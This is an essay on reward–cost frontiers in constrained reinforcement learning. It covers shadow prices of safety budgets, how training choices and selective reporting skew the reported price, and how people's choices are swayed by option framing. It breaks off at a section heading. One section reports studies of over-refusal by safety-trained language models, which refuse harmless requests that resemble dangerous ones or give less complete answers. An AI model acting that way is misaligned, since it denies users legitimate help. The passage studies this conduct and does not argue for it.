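# Does showing decision-makers the performance price of safety lead them to choose weaker safety budgets?

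## What a reward–cost frontier shows, and how it could change a safety budget

A safety budget is a limit on the average harm an AI system may cause while pursuing its task. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward. A reward for fast deliveries doesn't account for the people a delivery robot knocks into, so researchers often measure harm separately and cap it. To help whoever sets the cap, an engineer can train the system under several caps and plot the best reward it reaches under each. The resulting curve, called a reward–cost frontier, shows the price of safety, which is how much performance is lost each time the cap is tightened.

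People disagree about how seeing a reward–cost frontier affects the person who sets the cap. Some expect better-informed limits, because someone who doesn't know how much performance a cap sacrifices can easily set it needlessly tight or too loose. Others expect weaker limits, because the performance figure is vivid and someone usually profits from higher performance. Judging which side is right requires knowing what the frontier shows and what "weaker" means.

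### The constrained problem

The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process. A system observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, collects some reward and ends up in a new state, many times over. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. A second signal, separate from the reward, records harm at each step. With J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, and H(π) for its expected total harm, the problem is:

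maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to H(π) ≤ d

The number d is the safety budget, and a smaller d is stricter. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this as the standard way to write safety requirements into reinforcement learning in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the threshold as "a human-selected hyperparameter", a setting that a person fixes before training. In their test environments, simulated robots cross rooms full of hazards and fragile vases. The environments provide a harm signal (by default 1 for an unsafe interaction, 0 otherwise) but no threshold, so the designer has to choose one.

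Because H is an expectation, the budget caps an average. A policy can stay within the budget and still occasionally act dangerously, so the method in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a second limit on each action.

A limit on harm lets a designer choose the level of safety directly, which subtracting a penalty from the reward does not. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced those test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the profitable policy. With a limit, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. OpenAI describes this approach as "We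 pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". Ray and colleagues add that nobody can tell before training how much safety a given penalty will produce.

This is a good argument for limits, but a designer who picks an outcome never has to look at how much performance is given up for each reduction in harm. The frontier makes that tradeoff visible again.

R(d) is the highest reward attainable under a safety budget that permits d units of harm. The frontier is the plot of R(d) against d, and its slope is the shadow price, the extra reward gained by permitting one more unit of harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines it equivalently as the marginal change in optimal value when the limit is relaxed by one unit.

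Engineers can get an estimate of this number with little extra work. A common training method multiplies the harm by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, explain that λ tends to rise while the policy breaks the limit and fall while the policy meets it. The value λ settles on estimates the slope of the frontier at d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) therefore interprets λ as a "price", with a high value meaning that the system is giving up a lot of reward to reduce that harm. One training run gives the price at only one budget, so drawing the whole curve requires results at many budgets. For example, *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots reward and average harm against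 the budget in five simulated environments. A team that trains a system by this method will often already know the price at the current limit, but it is unclear whether the executive or official who sets the limit sees it.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the frontier R(d) is concave, which means that each equal loosening of the budget adds no more reward than the one before. The proof starts with two budgets and the best policy for each. How often a policy visits each state and takes each action there determines both its reward and its harm. The set of achievable frequencies is convex, so some policy has frequencies exactly halfway between those of the two. That policy earns the average of their rewards and does the average of their harms, so it stays within the halfway budget, and the best policy at that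 budget must earn at least as much. Paternain and colleagues also showed that harm limits and penalty weights produce the same set of best compromises, although it is far from obvious which weight corresponds to which limit.

The proof applies to the true frontier, over all possible policies, and estimated curves can violate its conclusion. In *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands that play the piano, one algorithm finished with its lowest accuracy under the loosest of four limits.

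In reinforcement-learning papers, "cost" means the harm signal, hence "reward–cost frontier". Regulators use the same word for the money that a firm or the public spends to comply with a safety rule, which corresponds to the reward that a system loses. Both quantities appear in an example from Rawat, in which a factory maximises profit under a cap on carbon dioxide. Dirty energy costs 2 units of money per item and emits 3 tons, while clean energy costs 5 and emits half a ton. The "cost" column of the results lists tons of carbon dioxide, and the money spent on production is counted in the reward. Using *harm* for what a limit restricts and *compliance cost* for the money is safer.

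The factory also gives a concrete example of a shadow price. Rawat caps emissions at 30% of what the factory would emit without a cap. The best attainable profit falls from 273.0 to 186.4, and the shadow price at the cap is 1.20 per ton. Switching one item from dirty to clean energy costs 3 more and saves 2.5 tons, and dividing 3 by 2.5 gives the same 1.20.

### A delivery robot with four budgets

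The numbers in this example are invented. A city official must decide how many collisions with pedestrians to allow a delivery robot per 1,000 hours of operation. The manufacturer has trained the robot under four budgets, and in each case it uses up the whole budget. The last two columns show the reward minus the harm from collisions, first assuming 10 units of harm per collision and then assuming 5.

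| Collisions allowed per 1,000 hours | Reward | Reward gained per extra collision | Net value if a collision does 10 units of harm | Net value if a collision does 5 units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | – | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 75 | 15 | 55 | 65 |
| 4 | 86 | 5.5 | 46 | 66 |
| 8 | 92 | 1.5 | 12 | 52 |

Suppose each collision does cause 10 units of harm. Allowing two collisions instead of one adds 15 units of reward, which outweighs the harm. Going from two to four adds only 5.5 units per extra collision, so the official should stop at two. In general, the official should loosen the limit only while the slope of the frontier, the reward gained per extra collision, exceeds the harm per collision. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies the same logic to forecasting errors, using an algorithm that relaxes its own targets until the marginal gain equals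 the marginal penalty for relaxing them.

Now suppose someone mistakenly estimates the harm at 5. A budget of 4 then appears best by one unit (66 against 65), but an official who adopts it gets a true net value of 46 when 55 was available. An error in the harm estimate changes the choice of budget only if it moves the estimate across one of the slopes. An estimate of 6 would still have led to the right budget, because it is above the slope of 5.5.

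Leaving out the harm is much worse. Loosening a limit never lowers the best attainable reward, since every policy that was allowed before is still allowed. Someone who looks only at the reward column will therefore always find the loosest budget most attractive. Here that budget is 8, with a true net value of 12. The frontier doesn't correct this because its horizontal axis shows only the number of collisions, so information about how bad a collision is must come from another source.

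Seeing the full table can loosen or tighten a limit, depending on where it started. An official who had blindly chosen 1 would rightly loosen to 2 on seeing the correct figures, and one who had blindly chosen 8 would rightly tighten to 2. This pattern is general because the curve is concave, so each unit of safety sacrifices the most reward at the strict end and the least at the loose end. Cautious people who see the curve learn that their caution sacrifices a lot of reward, while lax people learn that they could be safer with little loss. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CLAUSE*, found a stretch with little loss in a question-answering system with budgets for running time and text length. Tightening the limit on the number of steps made the system faster with little or no loss of accuracy. That result didn't involve safety, but a similarly flat stretch in a safety curve would be an argument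 for a stricter limit.

The table also shows how much harm each limit assumes a collision does. Choosing 8 makes sense only if a collision does at most 1.5 units of harm, and choosing 1 over 2 only if it does at least 15. An official who thinks a collision matters more than a limit of 8 implies may choose a lower one after seeing this.

One objection is to how the example is constructed. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a further reduction no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that the threshold should be set there. If harm works like that, the right limit depends on the harm alone. The official then can't use the reward column to choose the limit, and seeing it can only tempt them to set a weaker one. I would expect...

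collisions, at least, to work differently, since the eighth one hurts somebody just as the first one did. Practice is also looser than the theory. Ray and colleagues rank every system that breaks its limit below every system that keeps it, whereas *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) notes that practical settings often allow some trade of violations against reward, for instance because the limit already includes a safety margin.

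### Three meanings of "weaker"

The claim that a visible price leads to weaker budgets can mean three different things, and the robot separates them.

In one sense, a safety budget is weaker if it is looser than the one the same person would have chosen without seeing how much performance safety gives up. The official who goes from 1 to 2 has weakened the limit in this sense. This kind of weakening is the easiest to observe, because a before-and-after comparison or a control group is enough. It is also the least damning, because 2 was better than 1 by the official's own figures.

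An official can choose a weaker budget than their own values support. If they believe that a collision does 10 units of harm but pick a budget of 4 after seeing the curve, they have made a mistake, and the curve may have caused it. To detect the mistake, an observer has to know how harmful the official thought a collision was before seeing the curve. Otherwise, an official who wants the 11 extra units of reward between budgets 2 and 4 may lower their estimate of the harm from 10 to 5, which would make the choice look consistent with their values.

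Finally, a budget can be weaker than the strictest feasible one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a limit hard if it is set at the minimum attainable harm and soft if it is set any higher. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), feasibility also depends on the current state, and a budget is feasible only if some policy can keep all future harm from that state within it. Compared with the strictest feasible budget, almost every real limit is weak. Even the strictest budget in the table, 1, is weak in this sense, because a robot that never leaves the depot has no collisions. But that robot also makes no deliveries, and few people would consider letting it out a failure of safety policy.

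Showing decision-makers how much performance they lose to safety is most worrying if it leads them to choose a safety budget weaker than their own values support. A change in the limit from 1 to 2 is no evidence that this has happened, and a study that reports only the direction of the change cannot settle whether it has.

### The rival predictions

If the curve simply informs people, those who started with strict limits should loosen them, those who started with loose limits should tighten them, and people who agree on how bad a collision is should end up near the same budget. A sharper test is to change the harm figure while keeping the rewards the same. Informed choosers who learn that a collision does 5 units of harm instead of 10 should raise their limit from 2 to 4, while people who look only at the reward should not change theirs.

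Anchoring is the pull of a displayed number or starting point on a later judgement, and it can lead to looser or stricter limits depending on the starting point. Zhao and colleagues let users of their system set budgets or prices directly, and a similar control for safety would need a starting position. If anchoring affects the choice, officials whose control starts at 8 will settle on looser limits than officials whose control starts at 1, even though both groups see the same curve and harm figures.

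Commercial pressure can weaken a safety budget without any error of judgement. If the robot's operator keeps all of the reward but bears only a tenth of the harm, the operator's share of the harm from each collision is 1 unit. That is less than the lowest slope in the table, so the operator picks a limit of 8, even with an accurate curve and correct arithmetic. This budget is not too weak by the operator's own values, so it has to be judged by the harm to everyone. The prediction would gain support if choosers who profit from the reward picked looser limits than disinterested choosers with the same figures, or if a firm loosened its limit when a competitor gained ground, although its estimate of the harm had not changed. Such pressure exists without any curve, so blaming the curve would require showing that the firm's limit changed after the firm could see how much reward it was giving up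 for safety.

In selective reporting, the fault lies with whoever prepares the figures. A manufacturer might publish the reward column and omit the harm, or drop the row for budget 2 so that the only choices seem to be budget 1, which gives up too much reward, and budget 4, which looks reasonable. An advocate of strict limits could also leave out figures to make a strict budget look better. If selective reporting caused the change in the limit, the limit moves back once an outsider restores the missing rows or columns.

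The last prediction is that showing officials the table could instead lead them to choose a stricter limit. Many people may find it offensive to weigh injuries against deliveries, and an official who expects that reaction has a reason to tighten the limit or hide the table. It would be evidence of such a backlash if the public judged an official who chose a limit of 2 after consulting the table more harshly than one who chose 2 without it, or if officials chose stricter limits when they knew the table would become public. A stricter limit is not necessarily better, because an official who moves from 2 to 1 for fear of backlash gives up 5 units of net value by the official's own figures.

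## How the reported price of safety depends on who draws the curve

The official in the delivery-robot example knew the true reward at every budget, but nobody who sets a limit on a real system does. An engineer trains a few systems, measures the reward and harm of each, and plots the results. Each result shows only that a certain reward is attainable at that level of harm, and a better training method might achieve a higher reward with the same harm. Apart from measurement noise, the plotted points therefore lie on or below the true frontier.

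The price of a limit is the difference between two such points, one with the limit and one without it. The price comes out too high if the engineer trains the limited system badly, and too low or even negative if the engineer trains the unlimited system badly. Both errors happen by accident, but an author with a stake in the answer can also produce them on purpose through choices that look routine.

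### Checking a learned price against the exact one

Checking an estimated price of safety requires a problem small enough to solve exactly. Rawat's carbon-capped factory has only 18 states and 8 actions, so linear programming can find the best possible policy. Rawat also ran a learning algorithm on the factory ten times, each from a different random start.

The algorithm emitted 28.44 tons on average, under the cap of 31.35, and earned 178.4, compared with 186.4 for the best policy. Its learned weight on emissions, λ, settled at 1.40, while the true shadow price (the extra profit from permitting one more ton) is 1.20. That error is large enough to change a decision, because someone who thinks a ton of carbon dioxide does 1.30 units of damage would loosen the cap at the learned price of 1.40 but would have no reason to at the true price.

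The ten runs all gave about 1.40, with a standard error that rounds to 0.00. They all contained the same mistake, so an error band around the estimate would have looked reassuring but excluded the right answer.

Some of the missing profit comes from how it was measured. Rawat computed the best profit over an unlimited future but measured the algorithm over only 100 steps, which cuts off one or two percent. The algorithm also left about 2.9 tons of its allowance unused. At the true shadow price, those tons are worth about 3.5 of the 8 missing units of profit.

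The choice of baseline also changes the reported loss, even when all the underlying numbers are correct. Without a cap, the best policy earns 273.0 and the algorithm earned 257.8. The cap reduces profit by 32% when both results are exact and by 31% when both are learned. Comparing the learned result under the cap with the exact result without it gives a 35% loss, while comparing the exact result under the cap with the learned result without it gives 28%.

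### One simulated robot and several prices

Most systems are too complicated to solve exactly, so readers must rely on the results of training. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner in which two learning agents each control three joints. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step above a speed threshold counts as one unit of harm. A limit of 25 units therefore allows speeding on 2.5% of steps.

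Shmueli and Shperberg tried adjusting λ slowly in response to the measured speeding, adjusting it ten times as fast, and keeping it fixed at various values. The table gives averages over three runs, with a range where they trained several batches.

| How λ was set | Limit | Reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 (harm ignored), two batches | none | 2550–2683 | 400–474 |
| Slow adjustment | 25 | 2527 | 16.6 |
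| Fast adjustment | 25 | 1149 | 0.0 |
| Slow adjustment | 5 | 1974 | 18.2 |
| Fast adjustment | 5 | 1481 | 4.6 |
| Fixed at 1, four batches | none | 1905–2282 | 0.6–2.7 |

Slow adjustment already kept harm within the limit of 25. Fast adjustment removed the remaining harm, which the limit permitted, and cut the reward by 55%. Compared with the runs that ignored harm, the limit appears to reduce the reward by 1% to 6% in the slow runs and by 55% to 57% in the fast ones. The limit is the same in both cases, so the fast result is a poor estimate of how much reward a robot can earn under it. Shmueli and Shperberg present fast adjustment only as a remedy for broken limits, but a reader who saw only the fast row would conclude that the limit itself removes more than half the reward.

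The same problem is less obvious at the limit of 5. Fast adjustment of λ brought the robot within the limit and reduced reward by 25%, but most of that loss came from the way λ was adjusted rather than from meeting the limit. With λ fixed at 1, all six runs compared with this limit ended within it. Their two batches had average rewards of 1954 and 1985, about the same as the slow-adjustment runs that exceeded the limit.

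Even the 25% figure depends on which runs one counts. Shmueli and Shperberg had trained two of the three slow runs twice. They used the better-documented reruns and disclosed that the earlier pair would have given a loss of 10%. If they had published the earlier pair and not mentioned the reruns, readers could not have noticed the omission.

Authors also choose what to put on the horizontal axis. When the slow runs are plotted against their limits, tightening the limit from 25 to 5 lowers the reward by 22%. Plotting the same runs against measured harm shows that the robot with the stricter limit did slightly more harm, 18.2 against 16.6, because it broke its limit. The 22% therefore isn't a price of safety, since the tighter limit lowered the reward without making the robot safer.

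These figures vary a good deal by chance alone. When λ is fixed, the limit doesn't affect training, so the four batches with λ at 1 had identical settings. Their average rewards were 1905, 1954, 1985 and 2282. A 10% or 15% drop in reward, estimated from three runs of this robot, could therefore be due to chance.

Whether the robot appears to stay within its harm limit also depends on when the author stops training. With slow adjustment and a limit of 25, reward hardly changed between 800,000 and 1,000,000 training steps, but harm was 37.6 at 800,000, 3.9 at 900,000 and 16.6 at 1,000,000.

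Longer training can also reverse the ranking of methods. On another simulated robot, with four legs and four agents, a rival method scored 562 after a million steps, while Shmueli and Shperberg's method scored 1574. After ten million steps the rival had reached 1866. The rival caused almost no harm at a million steps, but Shmueli and Shperberg explain that it hadn't yet learned to move. An author who counts such a robot as a safe policy will make safety seem to require a large loss of performance.

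Poor training can also make the price negative. In a StarCraft battle between two groups of eight soldiers, Shmueli and Shperberg counted lost soldiers as harm. Agents trained to ignore harm won 63% of battles and lost 5.28 soldiers on average, while agents with λ at 1 won 97% and lost 1.75. The agents that ignored harm were free to fight in the same careful way, but they hadn't learned to in the training time available. A negative price is therefore a useful warning that the unlimited system is far from its best.

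Reading λ off the training log doesn't avoid these problems. Shmueli and Shperberg sensibly rescale the reward and harm signals to a common spread before weighting them, to stabilise training. Their λ is therefore a weight on harm and reward measured in standard deviations, not in their original units. An executive would be wrong to read its final value of 0.44 on HalfCheetah as a shadow price, with one more unit of harm worth 0.44 units of reward.

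### What a sweep of weights leaves out

Some researchers draw the curve by training with a series of fixed weights on harm and plotting the resulting reward and harm. This can skip budgets that a decision-maker might want. Suppose the delivery robot's manufacturer has only four policies, and the one with four collisions earns 78 instead of 86. It beats the two-collision policy (reward 75) only if the weight per collision is below 1.5, and it beats the eight-collision policy (reward 92) only if the weight is above 3.5. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the published curve jumps from two collisions to eight and doesn't show the official that four was possible.

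Nothing is lost on average, because a robot that follows the two-collision policy two thirds of the time and the eight-collision policy the rest also averages four collisions and earns about 81. The proof that limits and weights reach the same compromises holds because it allows policies to randomise in this way. But the official may not want a robot that is reckless for a third of its working hours, and a curve of averages does not show the difference between that robot and one that is moderately careful all the time.

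Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, measured how much this matters. In Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers food and materials, they counted killing harmless animals as a violation. They compared four training methods: fixed penalties, a sweep of weights, a limit on average violations enforced through λ, and a rule that credits reward only while the current episode stays within its own budget.

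All four methods produced the same curve of average reward against average violations. Reducing violations to nearly zero lowered the reward by about 16% with each method. Because the methods shared a network and training settings and their results agreed, this is better evidence of how much safety reduces reward than a curve from any single method, although it comes from one game and three runs per setting.

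The methods differed in how they spread the violations over episodes. With a budget of one killing per episode, policies trained under the per-episode rule exceeded the budget in 0.4% of episodes, and those trained under the limit on the average exceeded it in 1.3%, at nearly the same reward. The closest setting from the weight sweep earned slightly more reward but exceeded one killing in 13.8% of episodes. In a second task, where the violation was cutting too much wood, the figures were 10% for the per-episode rule and 55% for the limit on the average, though one training run in that task collapsed. A weight sweep can give an accurate curve of averages and still leave out the policies that keep harm low in every episode.

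The curve also depends on how harm is counted. The game's own achievement record registers only the first killing of each type of creature in an episode, so an agent that killed ten cows would appear to have killed one. Singh and colleagues counted every death instead. In a third task, they forbade attacks on distant enemies, which the unrestricted agent made on only about 14 steps in a million. Banning something the agent hardly ever does should take away almost no reward, so a small loss in that task doesn't show how much reward the agent would lose if it had a strong incentive to do what was banned.

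### Choosing the limit after seeing the results

With language models, even the unit of harm is a modelling choice. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, describe the usual approach. People compare pairs of responses and mark the more harmful one, and a model learns a harm score c such that

probability that people judge response A more harmful than B = σ(c(A) − c(B))

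where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 5 to every response's score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone can't tell anyone where zero lies. The designer has to settle that in some other way, for instance by labelling some responses as acceptable.

Du and colleagues set the limit at 0 "for simplicity". They first require every response to meet it, then require only that the average does, because the strict version is hard to train. The relaxed requirement is far weaker, even though the limit is still 0. Scores can be negative, so one response can score 9 if nine others score −1, for an average of 0.

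A developer might train with several limits on a scale like this and adopt the one that gives the most attractive balance of helpfulness and harm. This may be reasonable engineering, but the resulting limit reflects the shape of the curve rather than a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Citing it later as a safety standard reverses the reasoning, because that judgement should come before the limit. Using the curve to defend the limit is also circular, since the developer picked the limit for how it looked on the curve.

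Choosing a setting after seeing the performance price of safety can be legitimate when the author explains why. Singh and colleagues wanted their agent to use its allowance of violations, so they set the penalty for each permitted violation at 1, well below the 2.5 units of reward that a killing earned. That setting did not carry over to the wood-cutting task, where a violation earned only about 1.1 and the agents hardly used the allowance. The researchers name this as a weakness of the wood-cutting test.

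### The safety tax on language models

Researchers who study language models usually compare two models instead of drawing a whole curve. The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the drop in general performance caused by safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests. A tax of 3 means that the model scores 3 points lower after safety training. The formula leaves two decisions to the author: which tests go into Φ, and which model counts as "before". Huang and colleagues (2025), for example, used "safety tax" for the loss of reasoning ability alone.

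Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to interference, in which safety training disturbs parameters that support other skills. Their method uses a small set of general questions to estimate which directions of parameter change would affect those skills, then removes the part of each safety update that points in those directions. For very small updates, this leaves performance on the general questions unchanged while the model still learns from the safety data.

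They report an "average performance gain" of 42.74% for their method on the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, compared with 33.98% for ordinary safety training. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, their method scored 32.98% and ordinary training 19.74%. This average almost certainly combines improvements in safety with changes in general ability, because ordinary safety training, which is supposed to lower general performance, already scores a gain of 34% on the Qwen model. The figures are therefore not reductions in the tax, and a reader who wants to know how much usefulness was lost needs the general scores separately. The makers of both models had also already trained them to follow instructions, so the comparison measures the effect of further safety training, not the total performance loss from making a raw model safe.

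If a different update rule balances safety and performance better with the same kind of safety data, as these results suggest, then some of the performance loss comes from the training method. A policymaker therefore shouldn't treat last year's figure as a permanent property of safety.

The choice of tests can bias the measured tax more seriously. Researchers commonly measure safety on dangerous requests and usefulness on entirely harmless ones, such as school-style questions. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) points out that harmless tasks rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour. Such tests can detect side effects like forgotten knowledge, but they miss over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. It could refuse all such questions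 and still show no tax on a mathematics exam.

To measure the missing part, Yoon and colleagues used three collections of requests that look dangerous but aren't. They took four large models, made a second version of each with its tendency to refuse removed, and had another language model judge which version gave the more helpful answer. On the hardest collection, refusals explained most of the loss of helpfulness. On the other two, the judge still found the safety-trained models less helpful, mainly because their answers were less practical and less complete. Counting refusals would have missed this loss too, because the safety-trained models refused barely more often than the modified versions.

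Translating the requests also changed the measured loss, which was generally larger in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. A developer who tests only in English will therefore tend to understate the loss for users of other languages. One model, Qwen3-32B, seemed to lose little in some of these languages, but its safety training also protected less well against harmful requests in them. The loss was small because the safety training did little, as in the game where the agent had no incentive to misbehave.

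Tests made up only of borderline requests have the opposite bias. If a share p of real requests is borderline, the loss that users experience is roughly

overall loss = (1 − p) × loss on ordinary requests + p × loss on borderline requests

Suppose that 2% of requests are borderline, and that safety training spoils 30% of the answers to those and none of the others. A test set of clearly harmless requests would show no loss, a test set of borderline requests would show a 30% loss, and users overall would lose 0.6% of their answers. That average understates the loss for some users, such as a nurse or a security researcher who asks borderline questions all day.

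Yoon and colleagues measure the share of comparisons that the version without refusals wins. If the judge must always pick a winner, two equally helpful models would each win about half, so 50% needn't mean any loss of helpfulness. The differences between languages are easier to interpret than the figure for any one language.

Researchers don't agree on whether a given test measures safety or usefulness. Sun and colleagues list XSTest, a collection of requests that resemble dangerous ones, among their safety tests, while Yoon and colleagues use it to measure lost usefulness. Reclassifying the test can change the reported loss of usefulness without any change in the model.

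### Who benefits from a high or a low price

The inventor of a safety method benefits from reporting a low price of safety, because a method that keeps a system safe with little loss of performance is easier to publish and sell. The inventor also benefits if rival methods appear to lose more performance. A comparison can favor the inventor's method without any dishonesty, because people naturally spend more time tuning their own method than somebody else's. Shmueli and Shperberg, for instance, ran the rival methods with their default settings. Singh and colleagues are unusually wary of this problem. They write that if one method had beaten the others on both average reward and violations, it would have suggested that the rivals were badly tuned.

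A company that opposes a limit benefits from showing a large performance loss. It could cite the HalfCheetah result with the 55% loss, test only borderline requests, or compare a hastily trained safe model with a polished unrestricted one. Similarly, a regulator who wants to relax a rule can make it look worse by leaving out its health benefits. Supporters of a strict limit are tempted to make the loss look small, which they could do by testing only harmless school questions.

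Someone who weighs the performance loss against the harm will choose too loose a limit if the loss is overstated and too strict a limit if it is understated. Inventors of safety methods write much of the published research on these curves, so selective reporting should tend to understate the loss and lead to stricter limits. Weaker budgets are more of a concern when the curves come from companies that would have to obey the limit, particularly if outsiders can't check the curves.

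None of the papers discussed here measures how often authors select their curves in this way. They show that the price can change a lot when someone changes a setting, a test or a batch of runs, and it is easy to see who would benefit. Selective reporting is an inference from that opportunity and motive. Several authors also disclosed results that weakened their own case, such as the earlier HalfCheetah runs and the collapsed run in Craftax. These disclosures are little evidence of how common selection is, because an omission is visible only when the author admits it. A direct study would have to compare published curves with complete records of every run, or with plans that authors registered before training.

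### Reporting rules that would limit selection

The most useful rule is to fix the budgets before training starts. The author would publish a list of budgets, from very strict to too loose to have any effect, along with the tests, the length of training and the way of counting harm. This prevents the author from searching for an attractive budget or a lucky stopping point and reporting only that one. Including the loosest budget also puts the baseline on the same curve, so the author can't take it from a different experiment. Every result should show the harm the system did next to its budget, and the share of episodes that went over budget.

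Authors should report all runs, including failed ones and reruns. With only three runs per setting, replacing two of them changed the apparent loss on HalfCheetah from 25% to 10%, so authors who can discard runs can choose which loss to report.

Researchers should try several training methods at each safety budget and spend equal effort tuning each one. A trained system shows only that a certain reward is attainable, so the best result within the budget is the natural estimate of the frontier. However, picking the best of many noisy results overstates the reward, because the top result is usually due partly to luck. Researchers can correct for this by training the winning setup again and reporting only the new runs.

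Uncertainty bands need a label that states what they measure. Rawat's ± figures are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of an average, while Shmueli and Shperberg's are standard deviations, which describe the spread of individual runs. Their ±229 on the reward of 2527 corresponds to a standard error of about 132. Neither kind of band reveals an error that all the runs share, as happened with the factory's shadow price, so it helps to test the method first on a small problem with a known solution.

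An independent rerun is the strongest check, and it is feasible for simulated robots. A HalfCheetah run takes about 4.5 hours on a single graphics card, so testing five budgets and three methods with ten runs each would take about four weeks on one card if the other methods took as long. The rerun can't be an exact copy, because Shmueli and Shperberg's software doesn't fix the random numbers it uses, but an outsider can still test whether the averages hold. Outsiders can't usually repeat the training of a large commercial language model, but if the company gave them access to the finished versions from before and after safety training, they could test both on requests they choose.

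## Experiments on people who are shown a price

Even an accurate and complete curve can sway its readers in ways its author did not intend. Psychologists, health researchers and legal scholars have studied how people behave when they see what they must give up to get something they value. In their experiments, students chose between calculators, clinicians ordered blood tests and mock jurors judged car makers. None of these participants set a limit for an AI system, so the results apply to safety budgets only by analogy.

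### The pull towards the middle option

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 marketing students to imagine they were shopping and choose between products described by two numbers. One product was a $12 calculator. Models with more functions were more likely to break, so the choice resembled a small safety decision. The five models ranged from 8 functions with a 1% chance of needing repair within two years to 40 functions with a 9% chance. Each student saw only three neighbouring models.

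Among students who saw models with 8, 16 and 24 functions, 48% chose the one with 16. Among students who saw models with 16, 24 and 32, only 26% did. If preferences were stable, the share should have risen, because students who would have bought the 8-function model should switch to 16, the closest one left, and students who like 16 functions better than 24 have no obvious reason to want 32. The 16-function model apparently lost almost half its share because it was no longer the middle option.

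People tend to choose an option more often when it is the middle one, which Simonson named the compromise effect. Across five products, an option's share was about 17.5 percentage points larger on average when it was in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in 9 of 11 comparisons.

An option can have this effect even if nobody can choose it. Simonson offered students two calculator batteries, one that lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. Among students who also saw a 10-hour battery that never corroded, marked as unavailable, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. Only 40% chose it when the unavailable battery instead lasted 16 hours and had a 6% chance of corrosion.

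The range of budgets on a safety curve could work the same way. If the delivery robot's manufacturer plots budgets of 1, 2 and 4 collisions, the middle one is 2, which is the best choice when a collision does 10 units of harm. If the manufacturer plots 2, 4 and 8, the middle one is 4, which is worth 9 units less than the best choice. Both plots are accurate and include the best budget. Marking the budget of 8 as unacceptable on the plot might not help, given how the unavailable batteries affected the students.

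A neutral range is hard to choose because harm can't fall below zero, while a plot can extend to ever looser budgets. A thorough plot will therefore tend to have more room on the loose side. Including the loosest budget guards against flattering baselines, but it may also shift the middle of the plot towards weaker limits.

Simonson's evidence suggests that the pull towards the middle option is strongest when people don't know how much they care about each number. He asked 23 graduate students to think aloud while choosing, and analysed the 21 who managed it. When students picked the middle option, 71% of their spoken deliberations were longer than the median, compared with 32% when they picked another option. They also mentioned the difficulty of the choice more often, and most of them gave the option's middle position as a reason. An official who already has a firm estimate of the harm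 per collision can calculate the best budget, and has less need to rely on an option being in the middle.

Public scrutiny might strengthen the compromise effect. In a pilot study with 147 students, the effect was stronger among those who expected classmates to evaluate their choices. But in the larger study, the difference averaged only 2.6 percentage points and was not statistically significant. Simonson notes that the threat of evaluation seemed less convincing at two of the three universities and that the difference was significant at his own. That explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results.

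A separate group of 100 students predicted how others would judge each choice. They thought a middle option would attract less criticism, although they didn't think it would be easier to justify. Sixty-five said they would be more likely to criticise a person who tends to avoid middle options, and 35 a person who tends to choose them. An official who fears criticism from both industry and safety campaigners may therefore find the middle of the plot attractive regardless of the harm figures.

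Simonson also studied the attraction effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. When students chose between a $1.90 pack of beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 pack rated 75, 31% took the cheaper one. Adding a $2.20 pack, also rated 65, raised the $1.90 pack's share to 43%. A plot of training runs can include many clearly inferior points, which a true frontier would exclude. Some of the HalfCheetah runs with fast adjustment earned less reward and did more harm than runs with a fixed weight. Plotting those runs could make the fixed weight look better than it would if they were left out.

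*The Limits of Attraction* (2016) casts doubt on how often the attraction effect occurs in ordinary life. It identifies only five studies that found the effect with choices that weren't highly stylised. Shoppers choosing a television, for example, normally compare the pictures on the screens rather than quality scores of 7.3 and 8.8. This objection is weaker for safety curves, because a reward–cost frontier is itself a stylised comparison of two numbers.

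### Where the search begins

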